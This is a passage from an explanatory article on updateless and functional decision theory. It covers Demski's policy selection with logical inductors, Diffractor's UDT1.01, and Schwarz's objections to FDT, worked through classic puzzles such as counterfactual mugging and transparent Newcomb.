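Demski's other objection applies even when there is only one agent. A UDT agent doesn't discard possibilities that its observations rule out, but M discards possibilities whenever it proves something. This happens to B when it works out A's move, and to Drescher's agent when it works out the prediction. Demski therefore regards thinking for longer as a form of updating.

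UDT2 limits the damage by letting the agent commit itself early, when M knows very little. But M's early estimates may be bad, and the agent uses them to decide whether to stop. The estimates would at least have to reflect their own unreliability, or the agent might choose a poor program at the first interrupt. Ideally, M would begin with expectations that covered everything it might later prove, so that the agent would choose a program that responded well to each result. Demski knew of no method that achieved this. Logical induction, which he considered the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of early beliefs. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), he had already tried fixing a small amount of thinking time in advance, and had met the same difficulty of deciding how early is too early.

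## Later sketches that use probabilities over logical facts

Proof search specifies M precisely, but it gives no probability to a statement that the agent can neither prove nor refute. Another way to specify M is with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements. The most developed algorithm of this kind is logical induction, and several researchers have tried to build an updateless agent around it.

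### Prices for unproved statements

A logical inductor runs in stages. At stage *n* it outputs P_n, a table of probabilities for logical sentences, which can be read as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices while a separate process generates theorems. *Logical Induction* requires that no trader running in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount.

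This requirement implies several properties, all guaranteed only in the long run. The price of every theorem approaches 1, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability. Long before a proof arrives, the prices reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. If nobody can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" settles near 10%. The prices of sentences about the inductor's own prices also become accurate, which matters for an agent that has to reason about its own decision.

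The obvious way to use an inductor as M is to run it to stage *n* and take the action *a* with the highest E_n[*U* | A = *a*]. This works badly for actions the agent is nearly certain not to take. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the prices are:

- "the agent takes the $10": 0.001
- "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10": 0.0001
- "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing": 0.0009

Conditional on taking the $10, the agent expects 10 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = $1, so it takes the $5. A trader who recognizes the mistake can buy shares in the second sentence, but they pay only if the agent takes the $10, which it doesn't. The mistake can last because nobody profits from correcting it. Occasional random actions would expose it, but they would also bring the problems with exploration described earlier.

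A second difficulty is that if the inductor runs for longer, the agent may learn mathematical facts it would have done better to ignore. *Universal Inductors* recommends working towards a "logically updateless" UDT, which would treat mathematical discoveries the way UDT1 treats observations.

### An early stage picks the policy

Demski, posting as abramdemski, proposed a cheaper substitute in 2017. An early stage of the inductor chooses a policy, and the policy determines how to use a much later stage. The cut-off is a function *f*, with *f*(*n*) far smaller than *n*. Write Π(*n*) for the set of policies available at stage *n*. Each policy is a program that reads the table P_n and returns an action. The agent A then runs:

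```
m         = f(n)
best(n)   = the p in Π(n) with the highest
            E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]
policy(n) = a random member of Π(n) if explore(n),
            otherwise best(n)
A(n)      = the action that policy(n) returns on P_n
```

Demski's example of a cut-off is *f*(*n*) = log *n*. With base-2 logarithms rounded down, an agent that can run its inductor to stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at stage 19.

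The second line uses an unknown *x* because sentences about *n* itself can be too long for the early market to trade in. Stage 19 therefore evaluates a policy for a typical problem numbered between 524,288 and 1,048,575. Demski expected little harm from this, since the policy can look up the true *n* later. He also let the traders use exponential time so that the early prices are good enough for this evaluation.

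Two further conditions keep the estimates reliable. First, the exploration steps have to look random to stage *m*, or the agent would learn about a policy only in circumstances it could recognise. Second, Π(*n*) has to grow slowly. If thousands of new policies were added at once, the winner would probably be one the market had overvalued. With slow growth, a trader has time to bet against the whole group of top-rated policies whenever they are systematically overpriced.

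### What it solves

Demski described what the agent converges to on a list of problems as *n* grows. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $10, because exploration eventually corrects a false belief about the result of taking it.

Counterfactual mugging can use a digit of π instead of a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and would have paid $10,000 if it were even. An agent that has computed that the digit is odd can prove that the even case never happens, so it refuses. But if the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*), the prices at that stage give each case a probability near one half. Paying is then worth about $4,950, so the agent selects a policy that pays and sticks to it after computing the digit.

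In agent simulates predictor, the predictor can run the inductor to some stage *g*(*n*) < *n*. If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the predictor can reproduce the choice of policy and respond to it, so a one-boxing policy gets the million. The agent can finely tune its policy to the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing at least a 95% chance, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, each percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent $10, so the agent always one-boxes.

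XOR blackmail is a problem in which paying is a mistake. Omega sends a letter demanding money if either a disaster has struck or the recipient will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. In Diffractor's example, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which cost $10,000 to remove, and the letter asks for $100. People who would pay receive the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, while people who would refuse receive it only when they have termites. Including termite removal, the average loss is $199 for those who would pay and $100 for those who would refuse. The agent selects a policy of refusing, since its policy doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

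Policy selection does less well in the remaining cases. In one, a creator runs an agent only if it would predictably plant flowers, a task that is burdensome but better than never existing. Policy selection gives the right answer if the early beliefs don't yet include the agent's existence, but they might well include it if the designer supplied axioms about the agent. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski offered only a plausible guess that each player cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate that the other will. He noted that this isn't an equilibrium, since either player would gain by cooperating a little less. Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge for every *f* that keeps growing.

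### Where to put the cut-off

The algorithm doesn't determine *f*. If the chosen stage is too late, the market prices already reflect the digit of π or the prediction, and the agent behaves like one that updates. If it is too early, the agent commits to a policy using prices that carry very little information. A slower-growing *f* covers more problems but delays all the results above. With *f*(*n*) = log₂ *n*, the agent can't select policies using stage-1,000 prices until *n* reaches 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

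Demski called the method "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew of. Later comments on his post discuss whether there is a principled way to choose *f*. Richard Ngo suggested letting an earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), decide how stage *f*(*n*) should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra levels can help in particular cases but do not remove the trade-off. One would have to know which information to ignore, and finding that out requires either thinking about it, which is the problem, or starting with a lucky prior. Demski preferred to consult human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent might hand control to beings that we don't believe exist if it ignores too much, or miss out on cooperation if it ignores too little.

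Soto thought that experience or intuition might show which cut-offs tend to work, but that nobody could derive one me­thodically for every case.

In another comment, the researcher Paul Christiano asked how the proposal differed from UDT2. Demski answered that he could define his proposal precisely, which nobody had done for UDT2, and that it is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by *f*. He didn't expect it to solve anything that UDT2 couldn't.

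The proposal also changes what one should expect from M. From the outside, a decision problem is a function that can take different agents as input. But an agent inside the problem is a fixed program, and the more it works out, the less sense it makes to ask what would happen if it acted differently. Demski proposes going back to an earlier stage, before the agent has worked these things out, and using ordinary conditional probabilities there. Each stage gives its own account of what depends on the agent's choice, and none is uniquely correct, so on this view there are no true logical counterfactuals to find.

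Demski was less satisfied with how the agent behaves over time. Once the early stage has selected a policy, the agent must keep it. The policy may be able to copy better ones, but nothing ensures this. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which came from a discussion with him, questions whether an agent can go beyond this partial updatelessness.

### Dai's assessment in 2023

By 2023, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. He listed the major problems he had tried to solve, or hoped others would, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had a definitive solution to any of them and most were "wide open". One was whether to use logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, how to define either, and whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions when used in the theory. Another was how humans, who can't inspect their own source code, should reason about correlations between their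 decisions and other people's.

A commenter who works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent plans for the worst case over a set of hypotheses, took Dai to be suggesting that UDT might have been a wrong turn. Dai thought this slightly too strong but "basically yes". The commenter defended the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but not any of the old formalisations, and agreed with Dai that nobody had specified the idea properly.

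The commenter's own candidate was infra-Bayesian haggling. An agent starts with the hypotheses under which it can guarantee itself the most utility and works down until it finds one that holds up. When several such agents meet, each first demands its best possible result, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of them can secure what its members demand. The commenter compared this with modal UDT, which also searches from the best outcome down, if one imagines the proof system growing stronger during the search.

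The outcome depends heavily on how fast agents lower their demands. In Dai's three-player prisoner's dilemma, identical agents all cooperate. If one player lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may cooperate while it defects, and if all three lower theirs at very different speeds, they may all defect. The commenter described these ideas as half-baked and withdrew some earlier claims. Dai asked how an agent should choose its prior, and the commenter replied that the prior is subjective, an answer Dai had already said he would find unsatisfying.

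### What UDT1.01 gives up

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series, which began in March 2024, starts from the amount of computation UDT1.1 requires. If an agent makes five decisions, with two possible actions each time and one of two possible observations between decisions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations in which it might have to act. It therefore has 2^31 possible policies, or about 2.1 billion. A sixth decision raises this to 2^63.

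Describing the environment takes even more data. If the chance of each observation can depend on the agent's entire policy, the description needs a probability for every combination of policy and situation, or about 67 billion numbers in the five-step example. UDT1.1 assumes that all of these are already in its prior. Diffractor objects that the theory supposedly ignores observations but starts with an enormous amount of data, with no explanation of where it came from.

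A better search won't help in general, because for any policy, one can invent an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. An agent that must do well in every environment therefore has to check every policy. Diffractor's response, taken from learning theory, is to give up on succeeding in every environment and consider only a class with structure the agent can exploit. Diffractor also drops the requirement that the agent find the best policy overall. Instead, the agent chooses its action when the observation arrives, as in UDT1, and tries to improve on the policy it expects to follow.

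A reader of the first post thought that UDT had always computed the best policy in advance, and cited Dai's original posts. Diffractor answered that this idea was not in the 2009 post and was introduced with UDT1.1. Dai confirmed this by quoting his 2010 post, and the reader conceded.

### Local affineness and influence

The main restriction is *local affineness*. It requires that changing the agent's action in one situation has the same effect on the probabilities of observations whatever the agent does in the other situations. With two actions, 0 and 1, and two observations, 0 and 1, write π(*s*) for the probability that the agent takes action 1 in situation *s*. The probability that the next observation after history *h* is 1 then has the form

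*c*_h + Σ_s *m*_h(*s*) · π(*s*)

where *c*_h is a constant. The number *m*_h(*s*) measures how much the action in *s* affects what follows *h*, and is negative if action 1 makes observation 1 less likely. Its absolute value is the *influence measure*. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action changes the probability by three percentage points. In the five-step example, each of the 31 formulas has 31 influences and a constant, so 992 numbers replace the 67 billion.

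In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, Omega finds the agent stranded in a desert and drives it to town only if it predicts that the agent will pay $10,000 on arrival. If Omega is right 99% of the time and the agent would pay with probability π, the chance of rescue is 0.01 + 0.98π. Paying in town therefore has an influence of 0.98 on the rescue, which happens earlier.

An environment that isn't affine has an affine approximation near any given policy, just as a smooth curve has a tangent. Far from that policy, the approximation may produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Diffractor calls an environment *strongly* locally affine if this never happens. To see how this limits the influences on a given observation, compare the policy that takes action 1 wherever the influence is positive and action 0 elsewhere with the reverse policy. The probabilities they give the observation differ by the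 sum of the absolute values of the influences on it. This sum is at most 1, because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

This limit addresses a trap for updateless agents. Suppose the prior includes an environment that punishes the agent at the start for any later deviation from a silly plan. The agent will stick to the plan whatever ordinary evidence it sees, because it can always suppose that its situation is counterfactual and that its choice still affects the start. In such an environment, every situation would have a high influence on the start, which the limit rules out by capping the total influence at 1.

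Influence also gives a rough test of when early commitments should control a decision. If a situation has a prior probability of 0.2 and an influence of 0.03 on the first observation, making the present situation go well probably matters more than the effect on that observation. If the prior probability is 0.001 and the influence is the same, the effect on the first observation probably matters more. Diffractor suggests trying to prove that an algorithm's share of decisions governed by early commitments falls to zero over time.

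### The surprise game

Affine probabilities don't guarantee that the agent can optimise each action separately, as Diffractor shows with a small game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability *p* with which the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

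Each probability is linear in *p*, but the payoff is the product of two of them. Never fighting yields 0.5 and always fighting yields 0. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which yields 0.5625.

Diffractor's rule finds this policy without searching for it. The agent estimates its own *p*, works out whether fighting slightly more often would help, and then simply does whatever the answer favours. The slope of the curve is 0.5 − 2*p*:

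| Agent's estimate of *p* | Slope | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.30 | fight |
| 0.20 | +0.10 | fight |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | take the safe reward |
| 0.40 | −0.30 | take the safe reward |

Nothing here is random, yet no fixed estimate other than 0.25 can be accurate. An agent that always expected to fight 10% of the time would always fight, and traders in a logical inductor would profit by betting that it would. The estimates should therefore stay close to 0.25, sometimes just below it and sometimes just above, so that the agent fights about a quarter of the time and can't predict when.

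The method finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall. In the earlier coin game, where the agent gets $10 or $20 only if its choices on both sides of the coin match, an agent that assigns a probability below a third to taking the $20 on the other side still takes the $10. Diffractor accepts such failures and hopes that they will be rare when there are many situations, because gradient methods tend to work well in spaces with many dimensions. This hope rests on an analogy with other optimisation problems, and the analogy is least reassuring for the coordination failures that led Dai to UDT1.1.

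### Observations nobody planned for

So far, the agent has known how its environment responds to its policy. A real agent has to work this out, and Diffractor treats the results of its calculations as a second kind of observation. *Plannable* observations come from the environment, and the agent can decide beforehand how to respond to each possible history. *Unplanned* observations are the numbers the agent computes, such as the expected utility of an action. It could try to plan for those too, but making that plan would require further calculations, whose results it hadn't planned for either.

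The formal setting has finite sets of observations and actions. At each history, the agent has an "epistemic state" containing its current estimates of utilities, of its own policy and of the influence of its actions. The set-up includes no facts about the true environment. Diffractor's main result starts with any assignment of algorithms for using these estimates to histories, and considers replacing a tiny part of the algorithm at one history. By the agent's own estimates, replacing that part with UDT1.01 does at least as well as replacing it with any alternative. The result covers only small changes and needs assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong", so it falls well short of showing that UDT1.01 does best overall.

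*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* sets out the terms that the algorithm adds up for each action, and whose beliefs it uses for each:

- *Causal effects* on the future, which the agent judges by its present beliefs.
- *Retrocausal effects* on its past, which it judges by the beliefs of the past self that the decision affects.
- *Acausal effects* on other branches, which it judges by the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in.
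- *A correction* for cases where a past self expected its later self to choose badly because it would overlook the special power of an early commitment.

For the hitchhiker, suppose the agent values its life at $1,000,000 and is already nearly certain to pay, so its chance of rescue is 0.99. Judged from the desert, a small increase in its probability of paying affects its expected utility through two terms. The retrocausal term, from the better chance of rescue, contributes at a rate of 0.98 × $990,000 = $970,200. The payment itself contributes at a rate of −0.99 × $10,000 = −$9,900. The retrocausal term is much larger, so the agent pays. In counterfactual mugging, the gain on the other side of the coin goes into the acausal term, which uses the agent's beliefs from before the toss.

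The past self's wishes are weights in the sum, so they don't bind the agent absolutely. If the causal stakes turn out to be far higher than the past self imagined, they can outweigh a commitment.

Leaving decisions to a later self is normally sensible because the later self will know more. This argument assumes that the expected utility of committing to an action now is no higher than what the agent expects its future self to estimate for that action. Diffractor calls this the most dubious assumption. It fails when an opponent can see present commitments but isn't clever enough to predict later decisions, or when the future self's estimates are predictably wrong. The first exception is awkward because such weak predictors were one of the main reasons for UDT2.

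The same post also notes that an early self needn't know which situations a future action will affect, or how, if it can estimate the action's total effect on its own expected utility. For example, a person might judge that never revealing secrets is a good policy without listing when it would help. Using only the total effect reduces the description from roughly |A| · |O|^(2*n*) numbers to roughly |A| · |O|^*n*, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations and *n* is the number of steps. This is still exponential in *n*. Grouping similar situations could reduce it further, but Diffractor knew of no principled way to group them.

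### The missing inductor

A standard logical inductor can't supply the estimates UDT1.01 needs. The agent must be able to query any one of exponentially many histories without calculating its beliefs about all the others. As the *UDT1.01* series explains, a trader's bet on one sentence in a logical inductor may depend on the price of any other, so finding a single price requires working out the whole market. The prices can't be listed in advance either, because at stage *n* there are only polynomially many traders, each able to write down a bet of polynomial length.

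In the fifth post, Diffractor works on an inductor that can answer such questions one at a time. Diffractor considered this a critical step but still couldn't use the result in UDT1.01. The series page describes plans for ten posts' worth of material, with the algorithm in the eighth, but it listed only five posts in December 2025.

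## How the versions relate to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) and UDT both grew out of timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky discussed on LessWrong well before he explained it. Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, combining ideas from the forum with some of his own, because there seemed to be "little hope" of seeing TDT soon (quoted in the LessWrong wiki's entry on UDT). Dai then asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky answered later that month with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He published a full-length paper on TDT in 2010, and FDT followed in 2017.

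The summary starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Suppose someone knows the exact physical state each calculator started in but hasn't done the multiplication. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are independent for this person, because they already know everything that could have caused the displays to match. But if they learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, they will expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the abstract result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator. An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so it needs such a node too.

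A TDT agent sets its own node to each possible action, works out what would follow, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It conditions on what Yudkowsky calls the "rest of universe" in his formula, which includes the starting state of its own computation and therefore what it has seen, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky claimed that a correctly drawn graph would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but he couldn't say in general how to draw one when some computations reason about others without running them. He also thought that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with UDT.

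### The FDT formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as follows, with quotation marks here in place of their underlining:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the *a* in *A* that maximises E[*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*)]

- *x* is everything the agent has observed.
- *A* is the finite set of available actions, and *a* is one of them.
- *P* is a probability distribution over the variables in the agent's model of the world. Some of these represent physical facts, and others represent mathematical ones, such as the value of 6288 + 1048.
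- *G* is a graph showing how a change in one variable would affect the others, whether through causes or through logic.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" is a variable in the agent's model. It represents the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on this *P*, *G* and *x*. The model can refer to itself in this way through quining.
- do(…) sets that variable to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it in *G*, and leaves the rest alone.

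Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to define functional decision theory with an operator meaning "suppose this logical sentence is true", but nobody knows how to define one. They therefore used Pearl's do-operator and required the designer to supply the dependency graph.

*G* records what they call subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies the display of a calculator in Paris would write something different if the display were different. Coincidental similarity does not create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

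### Two full boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A when both boxes are visibly full. The agent sees two full boxes, so it intervenes on "FDT(*P*, *G*, full)". Let *q* be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that B was empty.

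| Output on seeing "full" | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000 × *q* | $990,000 + $10*q* |
| Take both | B is empty: $1,000 × *q* | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990*q* |

Taking B alone is better for every value of *q*. The agent gives up $1,000 even though it can see the million, because when it considers taking both boxes, it imagines a world where it would probably see an empty box.

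The paper's version of this calculation adds the term "Obs = full" next to the intervention. The general formula doesn't contain this term, and the figures don't reflect it. Conditioning on it would make taking B worth $1,000,000 and taking both worth $1,001,000, so the agent would take both, as a causal agent does.

### What the agent chooses

As written, the formula compares actions, just as UDT1 compares outputs for the input received. Slepnev complained in his 2018 exchange with Demski that FDT had dropped the idea behind UDT1.1 and "went back to UDT1", which he found mystifying.

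Two of the paper's footnotes partly answer him. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among policies instead of actions and intervenes on "FDT(−)", which represents the whole function instead of its output on one input. They left this version out for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, it matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Simulations must count as agents here, since the game with the $10 and $20 prizes involves only one agent and a simulation of what it would have done. So the printed formula corresponds to UDT1, and their preferred version to UDT1.1.

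### How it works out the consequences

FDT intervenes on a node in a causal graph. According to the LessWrong wiki, Soares recalled that Dai doesn't endorse this approach and is "holding out for" one that conditions on his program's output.

Another footnote in the FDT paper describes an evidential version that maximises E[*V* | "FDT(*P*, *x*)" = *a*] and needs no graph, which is almost exactly what Dai wants. Yudkowsky and Soares set it aside because nobody had a formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence.

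The two methods often agree, even where ordinary evidential reasoning goes wrong. In the paper's cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An evidential agent that expects to take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, so it values the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1. An agent of Dai's kind conditions on the output of its program instead of on what its body does. A ray that interferes with the body is no evidence about what the program returns, so the agent values "return $100" at about $100 and correctly takes it, without using an intervention.

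Conditioning and intervention differ when the agent is certain of its own output. Conditioning on any other output then requires dividing by zero, while an intervention overrides the certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer a common objection, that an FDT agent who is sure it will one-box, and is therefore nearly sure that the box is full, ought to change its mind and take both boxes. When the agent considers two-boxing, the intervention changes both the action and the prediction in its graph, however confident the agent was beforehand.

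Conditioning also preserves every correlation in the prior between the program's output and the rest of the world. An intervention preserves only the ones that *G* represents as depending on the output. Leaving out the others is an advantage if *G* is right, but the designer has to know which ones to leave out.

### What it does with the observation

In FDT, the observation determines only which node the agent intervenes on. If the agent had seen *y* instead of *x*, it would have used "FDT(*P*, *G*, *y*)" and left *P* unchanged. UDT1 does the same when it evaluates what would follow from S returning Y on input X, so FDT and UDT agree on this point, unlike TDT.

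The LessWrong wiki explains this in terms of game theory. Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount anyway, and carrying out the threat would now do Alice more harm than good. Her threat is irrational in standard game theory, which requires each move to be the best one available when the player makes it. UDT drops this requirement, so Alice should follow through if being the sort of person who does so makes theft rare enough.

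FDT is updateless only if *P* is the agent's prior. Yudkowsky and Soares say in general terms that an agent's model of the world might be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". An agent that used such a distribution as *P* would ignore the possibilities it had ruled out, much like a UDT1 agent whose M conditions on the input.

| Theory | What it chooses | How it works out consequences | What it does with the observation |
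|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | an action | intervenes on a node for its computation | conditions on it |
| UDT1 | an output for one input | M, which Dai wants to be conditioning | asks what S should return on it |
| UDT1.1 | an input-output map | M | looks it up in the map |
| FDT as written | an action | intervenes on a node in a given graph | selects the node |
| FDT as its authors prefer | a policy | intervenes on a node in a given graph | looks it up in the policy |

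### The coin and the copies

Counterfactual mugging isn't among the paper's nine dilemmas. Whenever an FDT agent in the paper chooses an action that looks worse given what it sees, its decision affects what it is likely to see. For example, a predictor would have left the box empty if it had expected the agent to take both boxes, and a blackmailer would not have sent the letter if it had expected the agent to refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents imagine they might have observed something different if they had acted differently. This doesn't explain why an agent should pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, because the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent did.

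However, the formula gives this result. With Nesov's stakes, the agent intervenes on "FDT(*P*, *G*, tails)". *G* has an arrow from this node to the prediction Omega makes if the coin lands heads, and *P* still gives each side a probability of one half. Paying is therefore worth $4,950, the same as before the toss, and refusing is worth nothing. The preferred version, which compares policies, gives the same answer. An agent whose *P* already included the result of the toss would refuse.

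In Dai's copy game, where two numbered copies win only by choosing different letters, the two versions of FDT can give different answers. Under the printed formula, copy 1 intervenes on "FDT(*P*, *G*, 1)" and copy 2 on "FDT(*P*, *G*, 2)". Suppose that *G* has no arrow between these nodes. Each letter is then worth $10 times the probability that the other copy picks a different one. What happens depends on *P*:

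- If *P* gives each letter a probability of one half for both copies, the letters tie, and the copies lose unless their tie-break depends on their numbers.
- If *P* gives a 60% probability to copy 1 choosing A and to copy 2 choosing B, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $4, while copy 2 has the opposite values. They choose A and B, and win.
- If *P* gives each copy a 60% probability of choosing A, both choose B and lose.

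UDT1 had the same problem with M. The preferred version avoids it as UDT1.1 does, by choosing a whole map and breaking the tie with a shared rule.

### Where the graph comes from

Soares and Benya Fallenstein tried a graph-based form of UDT before the FDT paper. It requires a graph with both causal and logical connections, in which one node represents the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each option in turn, works out the effects, and returns the option with the highest expected utility. The options are policies in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and actions in Soares and Fallenstein's shorter paper.

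For a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, the graph is simple. A single node for the shared algorithm has an arrow to each player's move. Now suppose that the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The opponent's move needs arrows both from the agent's algorithm and from a source of randomness. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the agent calculates:

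- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

It cooperates, though it would defect if the match rate were below 75%. If the graph lacked the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent's move, defecting would score exactly 1 higher than cooperating, however likely the opponent was to cooperate. The decision therefore depends on that arrow, and nobody has a general method for deciding when to draw one.

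A detailed description of the world describes particles, not algorithms. To build the graph, the agent would have to find every physical process that runs its algorithm, including copies in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Finding the exact copies wouldn't be enough, because the 80% opponent isn't one. The agent would also need a rule for how setting one logical node affects others. This is easy enough for a program whose code refers to the agent's code, but not for one that instead relies on its own imperfect model of the agent. CDT has a milder form of this problem, since someone must decide which collection of transistors counts as "the agent's action".

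FDT doesn't solve these problems, since the graph *G* is one of its inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can handle it. Proof-based UDT doesn't need the graph, because proving what an option leads to already requires locating the agent in the environment.

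### Supposing the impossible

A function that returns A on some input can't return B on the same input. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that FDT tells agents to suppose that it does, without explaining how. Schwarz had reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He raises three worries about such suppositions.

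The first comes from proof by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept that whatever follows mathematically from a false assumption would be true if the assumption were. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on this understanding, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

Second, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition. Since arithmetic contradicts the supposition, the agent's revised beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference, also covers FDT. Schwarz answers that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

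Third, the supposition covers more than one event at one time. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can hold fixed its actual answer to another. If the agent can't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated some of this. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people have workable habits for such reasoning, but it doesn't supply a rule. An FDT agent also needs to consider only a narrow range of impossibilities, mostly about how predictions would change with its output. Soares and Fallenstein had already granted the substance of Schwarz's first worry. In a purely formal sense,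 no conclusion from a falsehood is more valid than any other. Yet people can imagine internet encryption failing if P equalled NP, and this would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP.

Another defence is that CDT has the same problem. A causal agent that has taken two boxes from a perfect predictor will say that it would have left with nothing if it had taken one, so it has to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. Schwarz denies that this requires anything logically impossible. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a person whose decision function returns "one box", and such people could exist. He suggests that FDT use a similar supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This works well for a predictor who studied the agent, since the predictor would have studied a different kind of agent. It works less clearly for a distant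 twin running the same program, because the agent could have been different while the twin stayed the same.

### How far the objection reaches UDT

The objection applies differently to each version of UDT. In UDT1, M supplies a probability distribution for each output, so Schwarz's question becomes where those distributions come from. Under Dai's preferred answer, the agent hasn't yet worked out what S returns. It gives several outputs positive probability, so it can condition on any of them without supposing something it knows to be false. This avoids the first worry as long as the agent doesn't know what S returns. But the second worry then applies from the start, because a prior that gives positive probability to mathematical falsehoods never obeyed all the laws of probability. UDT2 also uses M, so it has the same problems.

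UDT1.1 has an answer to the third worry. It chooses a map that specifies the agent's output for every input, so there are no other outputs to keep fixed. The same answer is available to the preferred version of FDT. Neither theory specifies what other people's algorithms would do.

Proof-based and modal UDT evaluate options by the kind of implication behind the first worry, in which a falsehood implies everything. They avoid the problem because a suitable search order or the chicken rule keeps out harmful spurious proofs. They therefore have an exact account of what an option leads to, which Schwarz finds missing in FDT. Troll Bridge is evidence that an exact account can still be wrong. Policy selection with a logical inductor also gives definite numbers, but they come from an early stage, when the inductor's estimates may be very poorly informed.

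The published formula for FDT is in some ways less vulnerable to Schwarz's objections than he allows. Given *G*, Pearl's operator produces an ordinary probability distribution over the variables in the model. Incoherence arises only if the model also contains the arithmetic that determines the function's output. The formula's supposition is also narrower than Schwarz's description of it. He describes supposing that FDT in general recommends a certain act, but "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" refers only to the output for one model of the world and one history of observations. *G* also determines whether other FDT agents would act differently too.

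This matters for Schwarz's counterexample, in which a man wonders whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. According to Schwarz, FDT recommends having children, because the man probably wouldn't exist if it recommended otherwise. One reader replied in 2022 that the father's choice can't have been the same, since the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only has reason to believe it was the same, and said he would need to see a proper application of FDT to change his own mind. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because father and son have different observations and the graph has to specify how closely their decisions are linked.

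### Who does better, and in which problems

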